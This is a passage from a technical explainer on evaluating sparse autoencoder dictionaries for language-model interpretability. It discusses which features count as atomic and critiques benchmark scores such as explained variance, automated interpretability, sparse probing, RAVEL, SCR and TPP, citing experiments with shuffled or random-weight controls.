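A latent that fires from position 40 to position 60, regardless of what the tokens mean, can be easy to describe but is a poor candidate for an atom. Neighboring positions in GPT-2 have very similar vectors, and about 50 latents divide up the 128 positions. Another dictionary could place the boundaries elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues found the same arrangement in the latents that count characters in a line, where the model's calculation depended on the whole curve formed by the counts. The curve of positions is the more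 plausible unit, and each latent covers a piece of it.

A steady measure of distance from the start of a sentence is different, because it could vary along a single line. If a dictionary describes it with two opposite latents, neither is a complete feature, because one is active only when the distance is above a middle value and the other only when it is below. The theory of Peng and colleagues excludes such pairs because opposite directions cancel when both are active at equal strength, which violates the requirement that atoms be well separated. The line could count as a single atom under the theory if one measured distance from its lowest value and added a constant to the activation. But that atom would be active on nearly every token, so a sparse dictionary would be unlikely to learn it as one latent.

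The feature that marks the first token is the strongest candidate for an atomic feature. It is either present or absent, its direction is nearly the same in every text, and it is so distinct that a dictionary is almost certain to include it. But end-of-text tokens share its direction, so its meaning may be closer to "a new document starts here" than to "position zero". One could test this by putting an end-of-text token in the middle of a passage and checking whether later layers process it like a first token.

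## What validation metrics can establish

Moving a sentence to another position tests one latent at a time. To judge a whole dictionary of tens of thousands of latents, researchers usually rely on automatically computed scores. Each score measures a property that a good dictionary should have, such as accurate reconstruction or latents that are easy to describe, because the language model's true features are unknown and can't be compared with the latents.

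### Scores for reconstruction

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation **μ**:

1 − (average of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖²) / (average of ‖**x** − **μ**‖²).

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the average activation. It counts variation along a direction whether or not the model uses that direction, as with the GPT-2 direction that matters only at the first token. It also doesn't depend on how the dictionary divides the activation among latents, so a dictionary of compound features can score as well as a dictionary of their parts.

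Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, run the language model unchanged, then with the reconstruction in place of one layer's activations, and then with zeros in their place. If the prediction losses are *H*, *H*_rec and *H*_zero, the score is

(*H*_zero − *H*_rec) / (*H*_zero − *H*).

Suppose a model's loss is 2.5 with its original activations, 2.7 when the dictionary's reconstructions replace them, and 12.5 when zeros replace them. The dictionary scores 0.98 out of 1, even though the model's loss has risen by 8%. Some researchers insert the average activation instead of zeros. If that gave a loss of 5.5, the same dictionary would score only 0.93. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores that use different replacements. Neither version of the score shows which latents preserved the predictions,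 or whether those latents are the model's own units.

### Scores for when latents fire

Automated interpretability measures how well a short description predicts when a latent activates. In SAEBench, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A judge, also a language model, then reads the description and 14 new passages, of which 4 activate the latent and 10 are random, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the judge's accuracy. A judge that answered "no" every time would be right 71% of the time, so a score of 0.8 is only about 9 percentage points above that baseline. A perfect score wouldn't show whether a latent is atomic or compound, because a latent for blue squares is as easy to describe as a latent for blue things.

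Researchers already had reason to distrust descriptions based on the texts that most strongly activate a direction. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. These texts often seemed to share a simple concept, even when the direction was random. Texts from a different collection could suggest a different concept for the same direction.

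Sparse probing starts from a concept, such as "this text is in French", and tests whether a few latents can detect it. A program finds the *k* latents whose average activations differ most between texts with and without the concept. It then trains a simple classifier on those latents and measures its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, and a later variant called sae-probes uses 113 datasets. A high score shows that a few latents carry the information, but not that the model uses it. With 65,000 latents to choose from, the best one can also be a fairly accurate detector by chance.

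*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether single units respond to several concepts. It listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept, then calculated the share of listed units that appeared on every list. For four parts of speech, this share was about 38% for Gemma-2-2B's own units and 18% for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents. A finer score, which measures how well the strength of a unit's activation distinguishes the concepts, was 0.34 for the model's own units, 0.54 for the same dictionary, and 0.60 for a dictionary of 65,000 latents.

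The dictionaries clearly did better, but the comparison is weak. The model's "units" here are coordinates of its hidden state, and there is little reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. The finer score also gives the maximum value to any unit that fires for only one of the concepts, which favors latents that rarely fire.

### Scores for editing

Editing scores use the decoder columns as well as the firing patterns. RAVEL, which SAEBench adapts from earlier work, tests whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing others. For example, the edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. A program encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the dictionary and learns which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and for preserving the others. An edit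 that did nothing would score 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts but never change the intended one. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87.

RAVEL allows an edit to change more than one latent. A good score therefore shows that some group of latents controls a city's country separately from its language, but the individual latents could still be fragments or mixtures.

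Two other scores measure how removing latents affects classifiers. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a classifier for profession on data in which profession and gender always go together, so it may rely on either. They then switch off the *N* latents most associated with gender. If the classifier's accuracy on balanced data rises from 60% to 74%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), researchers remove the latents most important to one class, such as a profession. The score is the drop in accuracy of that class's classifier minus the average drop for the other classes' classifiers. Neither score measures the effect on the language model's output.

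In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) showed which scores depend on a dictionary's decoder by shuffling the decoder's columns. Each latent fired exactly as before but added another latent's column to the reconstruction. Chanin also tested a dictionary with random weights and the same number of active latents.

| Score | Trained | Columns shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
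| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Interpretability and probing scores therefore can't support any claim about the directions in a dictionary. The RAVEL score does depend on those directions, but its collapse is partly due to poor reconstruction. The model receives only the edited reconstruction, without the part of the activation that the dictionary missed, so a bad enough reconstruction damages every fact and pushes the score below 0.5.

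### Rankings that disagree

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 dictionaries of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Their eight metrics are loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, absorption, and unlearning. The unlearning metric measures whether suppressing certain latents makes the model fail questions about dangerous biology but not questions on other subjects.

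With 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on absorption, RAVEL, probing, SCR and TPP, but reconstructed activations worse than TopK and BatchTopK. The older L1 design did worst on loss recovered, but its widest dictionaries, with more than 200 active latents, were best at detecting a concept from a single latent. TPP and RAVEL scores were better for dictionaries with over 400 active latents, far more than researchers normally use. Karvonen and colleagues did not combine the metrics into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

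Increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design. But it also worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and lowered SCR in most. The decline in SCR persisted when the researchers varied the number of latents removed, which suggests it doesn't occur only because wider dictionaries need more latents removed for the same effect. The researchers suspect that splitting or absorption causes the decline.

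The better descriptions of latents in wider dictionaries could mean that mixtures are separating into atoms, as Peng and colleagues expect. They could equally mean that broad latents are giving way to narrow fragments or compounds, which are often easier to describe. The interpretability score does not distinguish these cases, but the worsening absorption is evidence that at least some of the change is unwanted.

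### Accurate reconstruction without the true features

Data with known features allows a direct check on the scores. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, of which 20 were active on average. They gave each dictionary 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, so both settings matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if any dictionary column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

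When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, with BatchTopK finding only 3, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance therefore did not reflect how many of the features a dictionary had recovered.

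The low percentages look less surprising given how unevenly features fire. The most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all firings, so a dictionary that represented only those could explain roughly half of the variance. This fits Peng and colleagues' theory that the most common atoms enter a dictionary first. However, differences in frequency can't explain the failure with equally common features.

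Crowding may be part of the explanation. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, and the overlaps from 20 active features add up. If every feature had strength 1, projecting an activation onto all 3,200 true directions would make about 40 inactive features look at least as strong as a typical active one. In Peng and colleagues' artificial data, with 8 active features in 512 dimensions, essentially no inactive feature would look that strong, and dictionaries recovered many more atoms. Crowding makes this a hard test but not an impossible one, since TopK succeeded when all features were equally common.

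Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, because real features are also correlated. On *SynthSAEBench*, which includes correlations and hierarchies, TopK again came closest to the true features.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three controls that could learn only part of what an autoencoder normally learns.

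- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary columns keep their random starting directions, while the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the columns can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder rows stay random, so training can change each latent's threshold and column but not the direction it responds to.

The reasoning was that if a score measures whether a dictionary has learned the right features, a fully trained dictionary should easily beat all three controls. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the main comparison, the trained dictionary scored 0.90 on automated interpretability against 0.87 for the best control, 0.72 against 0.69 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.72 against 0.73 on RAVEL.

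These figures come from more than one control. The table shows results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three random seeds.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
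| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No control matched the trained dictionary on every metric. The frozen decoder came close on one-latent probing but did much worse on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across models, layers and designs, the trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

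The controls still show that a good score on any one of these tests is weak evidence that the right features have been found. Some of the controls' latents also had convincing descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". About 30% of the frozen-encoder latents, which respond to random directions, scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Guessing would score 0.5, because the judge saw equal numbers of activating and random passages. The result resembles the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

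### What the controls can still learn

Shi and colleagues point out that the controls are not random dictionaries, because thresholds, offsets and at least one of the two matrices are still trained. This matters most for the interpretability and probing scores, which depend only on when latents fire, because the encoder can learn useful firing patterns even with a frozen decoder. The frozen decoder in the table contained some information about the model even before training, since the researchers drew its columns from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

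The soft-frozen decoder can learn even more. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction **r** is almost perpendicular to any given feature direction **f**. A column that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with **r** can still be

0.8**r** + 0.6**f**,

which has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a column has essentially no chance of reaching an arbitrary feature's exact direction. But every column can move a long way toward one. A single such latent could reconstruct at most 36% of the feature's squared length. If six of them fired together, their random parts would partly cancel, and they could reconstruct about 77%.

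A tighter limit leaves less room for this. At a required similarity of 0.95, a column can have a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature. With this limit, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691 and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681, while one-latent probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637. RAVEL was still close to the trained score of 0.720, so the looseness of the original limit does not fully explain the results.

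In five of the six combinations of model, layer and design, the gap between trained dictionaries and their best controls grew when the probe could use five latents instead of one. The five-latent gaps ranged from 3.0% to 7.9% of the trained score. Korznikov and colleagues consider these gaps modest. They also argue that the usual applications need individual latents to be meaningful, since researchers label and steer them one at a time.

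The RAVEL results are weaker evidence outside layer 12. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would score. Trained and random dictionaries score similarly there because even the trained ones do little better than such an edit.

A stricter editing test did separate the two. Makelov and colleagues took the sentences about Mary and John in which GPT-2 small predicts a name, and paired each with another sentence that differed in one attribute, such as the name to predict. They removed one latent's contribution from the first sentence's activation and added one latent's contribution from the second's, choosing the latents that brought the result closest to the second sentence's activation. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same word as it did with the second sentence's real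 activation. They made these edits in whole groups of attention heads that play the same role in the task.

They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed. A dictionary could have a separate latent for every combination of the two names and their order, so that swapping one latent would replace the entire activation. The edit would succeed without showing that the dictionary separates the attributes, but the large amount removed would reveal this.

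The standard for comparison was a hand-built dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. L1 dictionaries did much worse than it, but gated and especially TopK dictionaries came close. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder did significantly worse, so training had evidently improved the directions. The successful dictionaries were trained only on sentences of this type, and dictionaries trained on ordinary web text did worse.

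Shi and colleagues contrast this result with RAVEL, where a random control matched the trained dictionary. The two results are compatible, because that control was the soft-frozen decoder, and the fully frozen decoder did badly on RAVEL too. No one seems to have run the soft-frozen decoder on the circuit test, which would show whether a limit of two latents makes it harder for a decoder with mostly random columns to succeed.

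### Noise and two scores to avoid

Differences of 0.01 or 0.03 between dictionaries mean little if a score varies that much by chance. Chanin ran each of six SAEBench evaluations five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the evaluation's random seed. Chanin then used the spread in scores to calculate how large the difference between two dictionaries, each evaluated once, must be to be reliable at the 95% level.

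| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The interpretability figure comes from 1,000 latents. With 200 latents, the number Korznikov and colleagues used, Chanin's standard deviation was about 0.010. Korznikov and colleagues reported single runs, so their gap between 0.87 and 0.90 could be due to chance.

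Training adds further noise. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs with three seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven of the scores varied more between designs than expected by chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. For many of the others, a different design scored best with each seed. When Chanin compared very different designs, the rankings from different scores correlated moderately (0.44 on average), but for the similar designs they barely correlated (0.08).

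Chanin advises researchers not to use SCR or TPP. When 500 latents were removed, both scores fell as training went on, so they favored less-trained dictionaries. SCR also fell for two of four dictionaries at the standard setting of 10. On *SynthSAEBench* data, a dictionary with perfect copies of the 4,096 most common features scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. TPP at its standard setting had almost no correlation with how closely a dictionary's columns matched the true features. Two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka led in SAEBench are therefore unreliable, though Chanin's audit doesn't undermine its lead on absorption or RAVEL.

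Sparse probing scores tracked the true features across these 35 dictionaries, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. They did so even though the score ignores the columns, because good firing patterns and good columns tend to occur together in normally trained dictionaries. The shuffling experiment shows that they don't have to. The score also stops distinguishing between dictionaries near its maximum. With 16 latents, almost every dictionary detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

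Chanin couldn't check interpretability or RAVEL in this way, because artificial features have no text or facts attached. The audit also relies on one synthetic benchmark, which Chanin helped create, and mostly on one language model.

### Tests that bear on atomicity

Leask and colleagues' example of colored shapes shows which scores could detect a compound. The table compares their dictionary of six separate latents with their one of nine combinations. It assumes that all combinations are equally common and all features equally strong. The probing rows also assume equal numbers of blue and non-blue test inputs.

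| Score | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| Loss recovered | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| Automated interpretability | High | High |
| Detecting "blue" with one latent | 100% | 67% |
| Detecting "blue" with three latents | 100% | 100% |
| Changing a blue square's color, but not its shape, using a red circle | Succeeds | Fails |

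The compounds do as well as the separate features or better on the first four rows. They do worse on probing for "blue", because a latent for blue squares misses blue circles and blue triangles. They also do worse on the editing test, because importing red from a red circle also imports the circle.

Both of these tests require someone to name the parts in advance. A dictionary could pass RAVEL for country and language while its country latents combine other things that nobody tested. A low probing score with one latent is also ambiguous, because the dictionary may have compounds or fragments, or the network may not represent the concept as one thing. In Chanin's example, a model might represent the concept "is the letter L" as two features, one for capital L and one for lowercase.

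The absorption experiment on "short" removed the "S" direction from one latent's column and measured the effect on the model's spelling, so it comes closer to testing what the latent is composed of. SAEBench's automatic version omits this intervention so that it can run at every layer, which makes it weaker evidence about what the model uses. Agreement between training runs tests whether the learned features are unique, which doesn't establish that they are atomic.

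A fuller test of one latent would combine these steps. Researchers would propose a way to split its column, such as "blue" plus "square", and check that the network represents each part on inputs where the latent is inactive. They would then change one part at a time and see whether the model's output changes only in the corresponding way. As a control, they would repeat this with random splits of the column into pieces of the same size, since any large enough change to an activation affects the output somehow. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask's edits to the Tokyo latent changed one part at a time but did not include a random split.

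Successfully dividing a latent into the proposed parts would show that it is not atomic. A failed attempt would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have proposed the wrong parts. Evidence that a latent is atomic can therefore only accumulate as attempts to divide it in other plausible ways also fail.
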